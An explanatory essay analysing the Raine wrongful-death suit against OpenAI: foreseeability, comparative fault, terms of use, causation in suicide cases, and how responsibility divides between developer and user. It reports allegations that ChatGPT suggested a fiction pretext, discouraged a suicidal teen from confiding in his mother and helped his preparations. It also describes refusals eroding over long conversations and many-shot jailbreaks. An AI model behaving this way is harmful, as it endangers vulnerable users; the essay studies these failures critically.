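OpenAI also knew that users might become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, it described early testers using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and warned that such relationships might reduce people's need for human contact. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week study of nearly 1,000 adults. The heaviest users tended to report more loneliness and dependence, though this correlation doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the cause. These publications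 show that OpenAI recognised the general risk before Raine died, but not that it knew a dependent teenager could get instructions for suicide.

Altman's remark about teenagers is weaker evidence than it looks for the Raines' claim that OpenAI admitted knowing of the danger. Their complaint quotes him saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", followed by "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on a podcast in July 2025, after their son's death, and was referring to whether these conversations should have the legal confidentiality of talks with a therapist or lawyer.

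There is little public evidence of what OpenAI knew about the weakness of GPT-4o's safeguards in long conversations. The Raines say that OpenAI either discovered the weakness when it tested GPT-4o or learned of it in the following months, so they evidently don't know the date. They point to OpenAI's report on GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

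The gap is large, but length may not explain all of it, because OpenAI has built some of its newer tests from cases that its models handled badly. The more important unknown is when OpenAI first obtained the lower score. A result from 2024 would be powerful evidence of knowledge, while one from July 2025 would show only what OpenAI could have learned by running the test sooner.

The failure-to-warn claims also cover what OpenAI could have learned, and the family has more evidence on this point. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to five turns per session after finding that it could become repetitive or drift from its intended tone after 15 or more questions. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very long prompt full of examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests could overcome a model's refusals, and said that it had shared the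 details with researchers at competing companies. Microsoft's problem was mostly tone, and Anthropic described a deliberate attack, but either finding was a reason to test whether refusals about suicide held up over many turns.

The Raines also allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. A company can't easily plead ignorance of something the cancelled tests would have revealed. However, some of the criticism the Raines quote came from the team responsible for catastrophic risks, and it is unclear whether the longer schedule would have included extended conversations with suicidal users.

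The jury could also hear about the safety changes OpenAI made after the death. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines may be able to use the parental alerts and safety summaries as evidence that a safer design was possible.

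### Does a rule against an act show that the act was foreseen?

OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, a news report. OpenAI relies on this rule and its rule against self-harm, while also pleading that Raine's use was "unforeseeable". These arguments are in tension, because forbidding a use usually suggests that the company foresaw it.

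OpenAI spent money on training refusals and running self-harm detectors, and companies don't usually build expensive defences against things they consider very improbable. OpenAI could fairly reply that a single clause in its terms of use is weaker evidence of what it expected, since lawyers include remote possibilities and adding a clause costs almost nothing.

A ban in the terms of use can count in OpenAI's favour as a precaution, though probably only slightly. A ladder label that forbids standing on the top step may stop some people from doing it, but it is also evidence that the maker expected people to try. Terms of use are a weaker warning than the label, because few people read them and somebody planning to die has little reason to fear losing an account.

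### How fault reduces the damages

California's basic negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause, except so far as the injured person has "willfully or by want of ordinary care, brought the injury upon themselves", as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarizes it. For a long time, injured people could lose their whole claim if they had been at all careless. The state's Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and extended comparative fault to strict product liability three years later in *Daly v. General Motors*.

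A jury now assigns each side a percentage of the fault, and the judge calculates the reduction. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, misuse may count towards the user's share if it was a substantial factor in the injury, even if it wasn't extraordinary. Foreseeable misuse that fails as a complete defence can therefore still greatly reduce the damages the maker owes.

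In a wrongful death case, the dead person's share of the fault reduces what the relatives recover, even though they are claiming for their own loss. If a jury valued the loss at $10 million, the family would recover $7 million with the user 30% at fault. With the user 90% at fault, it would still recover $1 million, because California sets no level of fault above which a claim is barred.

The calculation is more complicated if some of the fault is assigned to third parties. OpenAI says that Raine also found information about suicide through at least one other AI service. Under a 1986 California ballot measure, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a son's love and companionship, but may have to cover other wrongdoers' shares of financial losses. The table assumes that $9 million of the $10 million is non-economic.

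| User's share | Others' share | OpenAI's share | OpenAI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | $10 million |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | $7 million |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | $6.1 million |

In the last row, OpenAI pays 60% of the $9 million, or $5.4 million, plus the $700,000 of financial loss that remains after subtracting the user's 30%.

Under California's jury instruction on minors, a 16-year-old has to be only as careful as a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would be in the same situation. Minors are held to the adult standard in adult activities such as driving, but OpenAI could hardly argue that using ChatGPT is one, since the company accepts users from the age of 13.

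Raine's knowledge could count for or against him. OpenAI can say that he had repeatedly seen its referrals to crisis resources, recognised a refusal on 21 March and knew that he wasn't writing about a character. His parents can say that an isolated and severely distressed boy could not judge what the chatbot was doing to him, particularly when it had mentioned fiction first. Age helps with both arguments, though less at 16 than it would at 12. The instruction also fits awkwardly, because it concerns how careful a child was to avoid harm, and Raine was trying to harm himself.

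### Can OpenAI rely on its terms of use?

Breach of contract differs from misuse of a product. A user can break the terms in an entirely foreseeable way. A clause in those terms also gives OpenAI little protection unless it binds the person who is suing.

In California, minors can make most kinds of contract and can disown them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, section 6710 of the state's Family Code gives the same power to the heirs or personal representative. Raine's parents could therefore probably disown his agreement with OpenAI. They would have to reject all of it, but they would lose little because their main claims don't depend on the contract.

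OpenAI would struggle to hold the parents to the terms directly. California courts enforce some releases that parents sign for their children. But OpenAI invokes a clause against Raine that requires a parent's consent, and OpenAI can hardly fault him for lacking that consent while also claiming that his parents agreed.

The parents are suing in two capacities. In the survival action they bring their son's own claims, so any valid limit on his rights would also limit theirs. In the wrongful death action they claim for their own loss, and an agreement they never made does not generally bind them. But if a person validly releases a company from a duty of care before dying, the company may have committed no wrong for which the relatives can sue. Californian courts have applied that reasoning to adults who signed releases before dangerous sports. If the contract was a minor's, the heirs can disown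 it, which should usually remove the problem.

OpenAI also cites a clause limiting its liability, as Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports. Its consumer terms at the time set the limit at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Even an adult's family would have several answers to such a clause:

- In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer's contract with the buyer did not restrict its strict liability for a defective car.
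- Section 1668 of the Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law.
- In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which arose from the drowning of a disabled girl at a summer camp, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a release of liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Her mother had signed it.

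The clause might therefore help OpenAI against an adult's claim for ordinary negligence, particularly if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, but in *Raine* it looks like one of the company's weakest defences.

The term about not treating ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth is an even weaker defense. It is a warning that answers may be wrong, but the Raines complain that the practical answers were usable.

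### What AB 316 rules out

California has separately barred developers from blaming the AI itself. Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In a suit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and labour unions were among those supporting it.

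The law does not bar OpenAI's main defence, which blames Raine and not ChatGPT. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316*, explains that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

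The user's misuse may still affect how a jury divides the fault. ChatGPT is presumably neither a person nor an entity in the law's sense, so OpenAI shouldn't be able to shift 20% of the blame onto the model and leave nobody to pay that share. The law is less clear about an argument that ChatGPT's worst replies broke OpenAI's own written rules. OpenAI could offer the rules as evidence that it took reasonable care, which is an ordinary answer to a negligence claim. If it also argued that the model broke those rules by itself and that the company was therefore not responsible, it would be very close to the forbidden defence.

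*Raine* began before AB 316 took effect. Californian courts presume that new laws don't change the legal consequences of past conduct, but they often apply new trial rules to pending cases. AB 316 could plausibly be treated as a change to those consequences or as a trial rule. The choice may make little difference in *Raine* unless OpenAI changes its defence.

### A contrast with the European Union

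The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover GPT-4o as Raine used it. It expressly treats software as a product, which settles for EU law part of the dispute still open in the San Francisco case. But its preamble excludes information itself, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is information.

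European courts will consider whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect in its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and gives the foreseeable behaviour of children as an example. A teenager's false claim to be writing fiction could well count as such misuse. The directive also prevents makers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person, so a clause like OpenAI's would have no effect on a claim under it.

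However, the directive could treat a family more harshly than California does when the user was partly at fault. If a defect and the injured person's fault both cause the damage, the directive says a court may reduce or remove the maker's liability. If a Californian jury found ChatGPT defective and Raine 60% at fault, his parents would still receive 40% of their damages, but a European court applying the directive could award them nothing.

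## Can a chatbot be a legal cause of a suicide?

Adam Raine's parents have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness, or a defect in its product, was a substantial factor in their son's death. California's standard jury instruction defines that as a factor that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm, and more than trivially. A factor usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it. The parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. "It's rarely one thing," the suicide-prevention expert Jonathan Singer said of people's reasons for considering suicide, in the report carried by the Oman Observer.

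OpenAI could lose on that point and still owe nothing if the court treats the suicide as a superseding cause, which is a later act so much more responsible for the harm that the defendant should not be liable. Comparative fault, by contrast, only reduces the damages.

### California's rule on suicide

American courts once held almost unanimously that suicide broke the chain of causation between a wrong and a death. Justice Duniway wrote the first Californian ruling on the question in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A widow and her children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. Duniway traced the old rule to English law, which had treated suicide as a felony and punished it by seizing the dead person's goods. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so he felt free to reconsider the rule.

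He held that if a defendant intends to cause serious distress, and the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, the defendant is liable even if the person acted deliberately. A merely negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The test is whether the person could have decided against it, regardless of whether he knew what he was doing. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), the California Court of Appeal treated such an impulse as a form of unsoundness of mind.

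Neither rule suits the Raines well. They accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing a requirement to refuse, but Duniway excluded deliberate acts that were not meant to injure. An uncontrollable impulse is also hard to show, because their son discussed his plans for days and had told ChatGPT that he had prepared an attempt many times and stopped. OpenAI can call that evidence of control. In *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a federal appeal court relied on *Tate* in ruling against the family of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a school official threatened him with punishment, because he had had time to consider his actions. The Raines would probably need a psychiatrist to testify that months of conversation with ChatGPT had worn down their son's ability to stop.

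Duniway left them another possibility by declining to decide whether a voluntary suicide should excuse a defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it. Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient’s suicide* (2026) reports that in 2021 an appeal court ruled against an addiction treatment centre on roughly this point. The patient had written that he would be suicidal if he left, and the court did not let the centre argue that his suicide was a superseding cause. But the centre had admitted him for treatment, and OpenAI will say that it never took on anyone's care.

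For that argument OpenAI has a strong precedent in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), which Chief Justice Lucas wrote for the state Supreme Court. Kenneth Nally died by suicide at 24, after pastors who knew he had attempted it before had counselled him. His parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. Lucas held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to make such a referral, even when they can foresee a suicide. Californian courts had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and professionals treating the person. He also called the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had seen Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had rejected advice to have him admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

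*Nally* is a serious obstacle to any claim that OpenAI should have rescued Raine, for instance by alerting his parents. It is a weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT made things worse. The pastors had encouraged Nally to keep seeing doctors, whereas ChatGPT allegedly advised Raine against confiding in his mother and helped with his preparations. Lucas was also reluctant to burden "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", but Raine was a paying subscriber. Lucas's fear that a duty to refer would deter people from giving or seeking help still applies here, because a developer facing liability might end every conversation about suicide.

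The Volokh Conspiracy notes that four of the other suits, *Lacey*, *Shamblin*, *Enneking* and *Ceccanti*, allege a breach of section 401 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Breaking a safety law can establish negligence without further proof of carelessness, but the families would still have to prove causation and show that somebody acted deliberately. A model's encouraging reply doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI meant to encourage a death.

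### The families who sued Amazon

Washington's Supreme Court recently reconsidered the old rule in a case against a retailer, Amazon. Since 2022, families have filed at least ten suits against the company over a chemical that their relatives bought and used to end their lives, and Halverson (2026) puts the number of families at 28. The appeal concerned four of the dead, aged 17 to 27. Their families allege that Amazon had known about such deaths since 2018, recommended other products that made suicide easier, and deleted reviews by grieving relatives.

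Amazon won in the state's court of appeals in 2024. The judges relied on the older principles that nobody has a general duty to protect others from suicide and that an intentional suicide breaks the causal chain, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). In a separate federal case, *McCarthy*, a judge had reasoned that warnings could not have prevented the deaths because the buyers wanted the product for its known danger.

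The state Supreme Court reversed the appeal ruling on 19 February 2026. Justice Whitener (2026), in *Scott v. Amazon.com*, reasoned as follows:

1. The old rule came from a 1930 case in which a man killed himself after a taxi injured him. Later judges had explained that suicide wasn't a reasonable risk of careless driving.
2. In a 1971 case against a hospital, the staff already knew that the patient was suicidal. That knowledge created a duty to guard against the foreseeable result, so the suicide did not excuse the hospital.
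3. The families allege that Amazon, too, knew of the risk before it made the sales.
4. A court must assume that this is true when a defendant asks for dismissal. A jury should therefore decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of how Amazon sold the chemical.

Amazon can still raise misuse and other defences, and no jury has found that it caused a death. Three other justices wrote separately. Justice González wrote that "algorithms are not neutral" and compared Amazon's recommendations to putting the products together on a shelf. Justice Mungia would have gone further than Whitener by abolishing the old rule, reasoning that people who end their lives act under the duress of pain and so do not act voluntarily in the legal sense. Justice Gordon McCloud objected to replacing one blanket rule with another and would have let the jury decide voluntariness in each case.

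The comparison favours the Raines on the question of knowledge. Amazon allegedly knew that some buyers of a product were suicidal, whereas one particular user told ChatGPT that he was. Whether OpenAI therefore knew is disputable, since perhaps no employee read his statements. But a company that builds software to detect such statements can't easily claim it had no way of knowing.

The comparison is less helpful on causation, because Amazon supplied the physical means of death, while ChatGPT supplied words, some of which a determined person might have found elsewhere. The reasoning in *McCarthy* could also hurt the Raines' failure-to-warn claims, because a warning that suicide was dangerous would have told their son nothing new. Their better argument is that a warning to parents would have led them to supervise him or take ChatGPT away.

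Washington's ruling doesn't bind California courts, and Judge Schulman, as a trial judge, can't simply discard *Tate*. Still, one of Mungia's arguments applies almost unchanged in California. He traced the old rule to a period when people who were even slightly at fault for their injuries recovered nothing. *Tate* dates from that period too, 15 years before California adopted comparative fault. A California court could now reasonably ask why a suicide should end a claim when other kinds of fault only reduce the damages. Nevada has also moved away from the old rule, though many states keep it.

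### Would he have died anyway?

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). It points to his years of suicidal thoughts, his medication, the information he found elsewhere and the people who he said ignored him.

His history is the most important of these. If his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, ChatGPT didn't create them. But he had lived with them for about five years, and most people at high risk don't die by suicide within any given year or two. His history made him more likely to die by suicide than another teenager, but it didn't make his death in April 2025 likely. Something else may therefore have made the difference, though not necessarily ChatGPT. It could have been the medication, but testing that would take medical records and the dates of any change in dose, not just his remarks to a chatbot.

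The argument that he might have got the same general facts from another AI service or a website answers only part of the family's case. Neither source could have told him, in reply to his own message, to keep his plans out of sight.

American courts generally do not excuse someone who creates a danger just because others, such as the people who allegedly ignored Adam Raine, failed to prevent the harm. Their inaction could matter more to the claim that OpenAI should have sent an alert, because an alert might have changed little if adults already knew he was suicidal and did nothing. His parents say they did not know.

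Each alleged wrong therefore needs its own account of what would have happened without it.

| Alleged wrong | What the family would need to show | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Giving practical information | He would not have found and used the same information elsewhere | Search history and his chats with other services |
| Discouraging him from confiding in people | He would probably have told someone, or someone would have noticed | What he did after each reply |
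| Helping on the last night | A refusal would have stopped or delayed him | The timing of his last messages and actions |
| Sending no alert | Someone would have received it and acted | How his parents responded to earlier signs of trouble |

The family's best argument may be the one in the second row. Raine wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave the evidence out. If the records show that he had been about to leave it out and then hid it, a jury could find that the reply removed a particular chance of rescue. Raine's message might also hurt the family's case under *Tate*, since a person who hopes to be stopped may still have some control.

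### Taking the victim as found

The Raines can answer the argument about their son's history by citing an old principle of injury law, that a defendant takes the victim as he finds him. If a careless driver hits someone with unusually brittle bones, the driver must pay for the broken leg even though most people would have only been bruised. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can't escape liability just because a less troubled teenager would have survived the same conversations.

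The principle settles how much harm a defendant must pay for once the defendant has caused some, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused any. A driver isn't liable for breaking a bone that was already broken. OpenAI might also use Raine's history to argue for lower damages, because compensation for a death depends partly on how long the person would otherwise have lived.

A vulnerability that the defendant knew about can help the family more, because it affects what counts as reasonable care. This was the basis of the hospital case that Whitener followed. Justice Kaufman took a similar view in *Nally*. He thought the pastors did owe the young man a duty, because they had offered to treat severe depression and he had come to depend on them, but he agreed that they had neither breached it nor caused his death. When OpenAI stresses how much Raine told ChatGPT about his past, it helps his parents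 argue that ordinary caution was not enough.

The family of Mathias Habib is in nearly the opposite position. By their account, reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally for almost three years, until he asked it about Stoicism in January 2026. The family also says that police investigators named the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. If the family is right, OpenAI can't blame a long history of mental illness. But it also had less warning, at least until 30 March, when he asked about ending his life. He died 23 days later. Teenagers often hide distress, so the absence of a recorded illness doesn't prove that he was well. The police also have no special method for separating one influence from another.

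### How could anyone show influence?

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of the order of events. They show whether a user brought up an idea before the chatbot did, and whether a plan became more definite after a particular reply. They can't show what the user would have done after a different reply, and they leave out nearly everything that happened outside the chat. Messages to friends, school records and location data could fill some of the gaps.

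A rise in use is harder to interpret. Raine spent more time on ChatGPT as his condition worsened, which one would expect whether the chatbot was harming him or worsening depression was driving him towards it. An investigator could check, over shorter periods, whether his mood usually fell after long sessions or whether long sessions usually followed bad days. The answer might remain unclear with only a few months of messages from one person.

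Comparing similar people would help if researchers could match users on age, history and severity. Suppose that people exposed to some feature of a chatbot die at RR times the rate of otherwise similar people. On simple assumptions, the probability that the feature caused a given death among the exposed is

(RR − 1) / RR

If chatbot users die by suicide at 1.5 times the rate of comparable non-users, the probability that the chatbot caused a given user's suicide is 33%. That probability passes 50%, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only when the rate more than doubles. A chatbot could therefore cause many suicides even if statistics alone couldn't prove that it caused any particular one.

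The formula can also be misleading. For example, a chatbot might save 30 of the 100 people in a group who would otherwise have died, and cause the deaths of 30 others. The group would still have 100 deaths, the same as an identical group that doesn't use the chatbot, so RR would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 of the deaths. A chatbot that doesn't raise the total number of deaths could therefore still have harmed Raine, so evidence about the individual is essential.

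Each side is likely to call psychiatrists to reconstruct his state of mind. In a psychological autopsy, an expert interviews relatives and friends and studies medical and digital records to work out what led to a death. The method can identify illness and recent stresses, but it is weaker at ranking causes because everyone involved already knows the person died by suicide. In this case, the closest witnesses are also suing. California judges can exclude speculative expert opinion.

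### A million conversations a week

Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that if ChatGPT has 900 million users, OpenAI's estimate implies that 1.35 million of them show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. This figure counts what people say to ChatGPT, not what happens to them afterwards, so it does not measure harm, as critics might claim, or how many people ChatGPT has a chance to help, as defenders might.

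Many users would be suicidal even if chatbots did not exist. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 1,560 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide in an average week even if it had no effect on anyone. Altman made a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview and got about 1,500. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 5%, there would be 78 more or fewer deaths a week. The number of people mentioning suicide could be 1.35 million in either case.

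Research published in 2025 and 2026 is related to this question but mostly doesn't address it directly. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but did not measure suicidal thoughts. All participants used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show what would have happened without one.

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They compared people assigned to use the chatbot with people assigned to a waiting list, and symptoms improved more among those who used it. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help some people, but Therabot was trained for therapy and staff monitored its conversations. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a general chatbot affects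 a teenager who uses it alone at night.

Danish psychiatrists looked for this harm more directly by searching the records of nearly 54,000 patients for notes about chatbots. They found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including worse delusions and suicidal thoughts. Without a comparison group, they couldn't estimate how often chatbots cause such harm. Clinicians may have missed many cases because they had no reason to ask every patient about chatbots, and they may have blamed chatbots for some symptoms that would have worsened anyway.

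A trial that counted deaths would be impractical as well as unethical. To detect a 20% increase in the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, researchers would need to follow about three million people in each group for a year. Suicidal thoughts are far more common, so a trial measuring them could be much smaller. It could ethically compare a standard chatbot with a more cautious one, as long as people were ready to step in when a participant was in danger.

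## How should responsibility be divided between developer and user?

Something can cause a death without being morally responsible for it, as when a short circuit starts a fatal fire. So even proof that ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam Raine's death wouldn't settle how responsible OpenAI or Raine was for those replies. Moral responsibility, unlike the fault a jury assigns, also doesn't have to be divided into percentages that add up to 100.

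### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains that philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person responsible for an action. The person must have had enough control over it and known enough about it. The knowledge condition may have as many as four parts: the person must know what they are doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and that they could do something else.

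A user who gives a false purpose knows it is false and chooses to type it, so he meets part of both conditions. He probably knows much less about the chatbot. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening. Someone in a suicidal crisis may also be unable to see any alternative. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people deserve blame only if they believed they had alternatives and understood what those meant. Carolina Sartorio disagrees only about cases in which believing there was no alternative played no part in the decision. In a suicidal crisis that belief is often central, so both views would probably excuse the user to some extent.

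"Blame" is an awkward word to use when someone's act mainly hurts himself. Holding a user responsible for getting round a safeguard means treating the act as his own, without implying that he deserved what followed.

Developers have wide but incomplete control over their chatbots. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, but Goethe could no longer change the copies his readers had. Game developers can update a game after release. Chatbot companies can also issue updates, monitor conversations and block topics, although users help write the story. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are responsible for broadly foreseeable harm even though they can't fully control what a chatbot writes.

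Their comparison depends on the idea that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. That idea fits a user's attachment to a devoted companion better than practical information about suicide, which is just as dangerous whether or not the reader is pretending.

Most philosophers accept ignorance as an excuse only if it isn't the person's own fault, so a developer can't excuse itself merely by saying that it didn't know about a weakness. Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Cancelling a safety test could be one. Some philosophers would still excuse the company unless its staff realised at the time that they were wrong to cancel the test, but that standard would excuse much ordinary carelessness.

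Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets a stricter standard. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interests. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant to seem attentive and invite people to rely on it for months. They are then obliged to know about harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. A developer that could have detected such harm but didn't has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

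Critics of similar proposals for online platforms argue that the companies' interests conflict too deeply with their users' for the companies to be fiduciaries, and that the label may discourage stronger regulation. Lange concedes that a company can look for these harms only by watching its users more closely. But the obligation to know doesn't depend on the label, since anyone who sells a product to millions of people has some duty to find out what it does to them.

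### Could nobody be responsible?

No OpenAI employee wrote the replies Raine received on his last night, and nobody could have predicted their exact words. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem* (2025)). *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* explains that in most such cases no human controlled the event or could have predicted it. No one is then responsible unless society makes someone responsible, for instance by passing a law.

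Whether chatbots create a responsibility gap depends on how specifically a developer must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some philosophers think people must foresee exactly the kind of event that occurs, while others require only a general awareness that somebody could get hurt. The general standard seems more reasonable, since the owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without knowing which visitor it will bite. OpenAI could not have foreseen the exact sentence its chatbot would send a particular teenager, but it trained the chatbot not to give self-harm instructions, which shows that it foresaw the general danger. Any responsibility gap therefore applies more to the wording of a reply than to the kind of reply.

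Philosophers who do see a gap have suggested ways to fill it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists several, including John Danaher's work on the gap between people's wish to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it. Daniel Tigard emphasises a forward-looking duty to put things right. Trystan Goetze argues that people can bear responsibility for a machine's conduct because of their close connection to it. On either of the last two views, a developer would have to answer for a harmful reply it did not choose.

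Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whom *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites, argue that accountability makes sense only if one party has knowledge and control at the same time. When a chatbot conversation starts, usually only the user knows why he is asking, while the developer controls how the system answers. If the user says that he is suicidal, that information reaches the system, and the developer decides what the system does with such a message.

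People may blame whoever is nearest to a failure if no one explains the developer's part in it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) applies Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a person close to a machine absorbs the blame, which protects the system around it. With chatbots, that person may be a user who was already vulnerable.

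### Five questions

Five questions can help to establish how far each side met the two conditions.

1. Did the user mean to defeat a safeguard? If so, the act was more fully the user's own. Nobody can mean to defeat a safeguard without noticing it.
2. Had the user already disclosed an intention to harm himself? A disclosure gives the developer's system a reason to doubt any harmless explanation that follows.
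3. Who offered the pretext? Inventing a false purpose takes more planning than agreeing to one that the chatbot has suggested, and a developer can hardly complain that a user accepted its product's suggestion.
4. How much skill or persistence did it take? Skill suggests a deliberate plan, and a skilful attack is harder to prevent. Persistence is ambiguous, because a person may keep asking as a strategy or because he can't stop thinking about death. It also gives the developer more chances to notice.
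5. Did the developer know of the weakness and have a remedy? Knowledge should include whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Lange adds that independent reviewers should check any claim that monitoring is not feasible.

The answers should lead to separate judgments of the user and the developer instead of a single score. A user can be highly responsible for deceiving the chatbot, and the developer can still be highly responsible for a safeguard that any deception would have defeated.

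The four people in this table are invented. Each gets information from a chatbot that its developer meant to withhold.

| | Security tester | Novelist | Teenager in crisis | Worn-down adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to defeat a safeguard? | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Had disclosed suicidal intent? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who offered the pretext? | The tester | The novelist, truthfully | The chatbot | Nobody |
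| Skill or persistence | Great skill | Little of either | Little of either | Hundreds of turns, no skill |
| Did the developer know and have a remedy? | No | Yes | Yes | It knew, but had only partial remedies |

Suppose a security tester spends a week building a new attack on a chatbot, then reports it to the developer. She is almost entirely responsible for the unsafe reply her attack produces, and she deserves credit for exposing the weakness. Once she reports it, the developer knows about the weakness and has more responsibility to other users. If the developer does nothing and someone in a crisis later uses the same attack, it can't claim to have been surprised. If she had published the attack instead, she would share responsibility for what people did with it, but the developer would still be responsible for how long it left the weakness unfixed.

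The novelist says truthfully that he is writing a novel and receives far more detail than his chapter needs. He hasn't circumvented anything. If he prints the details, he is responsible for that choice. The developer has failed even if nobody is hurt, because its chatbot would have given the same answer to someone in danger who told the same story. Lange similarly argues that a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee profits has done wrong even if the investment succeeds.

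The teenager is 15 and told the chatbot an hour ago that he wants to die. When he asks a practical question, it declines but offers to help if he is writing a story. He says he is, knowing this is untrue, so he isn't merely passive, but he only accepts the chatbot's offer. The developer is heavily responsible because it had a way to make the chatbot keep taking his disclosure into account and hadn't switched it on. The exchange on 21 March in *Raine* was similar, although ChatGPT had mentioned writing before it resisted, and the public record doesn't show whether the model still had access to Raine's earlier disclosures.

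If the teenager had instead disclosed nothing and invented the story himself, the developer would be much less responsible for that reply. The teenager would be only slightly more responsible, since he would still be 15 and in crisis.

The adult talks to the chatbot every night after a divorce. Early on she mentions suicidal thoughts, and it urges her to see a doctor. Over several hundred turns it comes to agree with her that nothing will improve, and when she asks a practical question, it answers. Lange points out that a user who reads one exchange at a time has little chance of detecting a drift that takes months, while a developer can see it in data from many users. This weakens the argument that she is responsible because she chose to keep talking. People reason this way about drunk drivers, who may have little control at the wheel, but those drivers chose to drink knowing what alcohol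 does.

The chatbot's developer knew from tests that refusals weakened over time, but it had no complete fix. It could still have warned users or limited session length. If it found no acceptable way to reduce the danger, it would have had to consider whether to offer such conversations at all. The user would bear more responsibility if she had learned that refusals wear off and had returned each night to exploit this.

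The five questions work less well for another kind of user. Suppose an engineer hides his despair completely and spends a weekend devising an attack that no tester has found. On nearly every question, responsibility falls on him, and the developer bears little. But he may be as desperate as the teenager, since people can plan carefully while they are very ill. The questions about intent and skill help establish whether he deceived the chatbot, but not how freely he chose to do it. The five questions are therefore a better guide to the developer's responsibility than to the user's.

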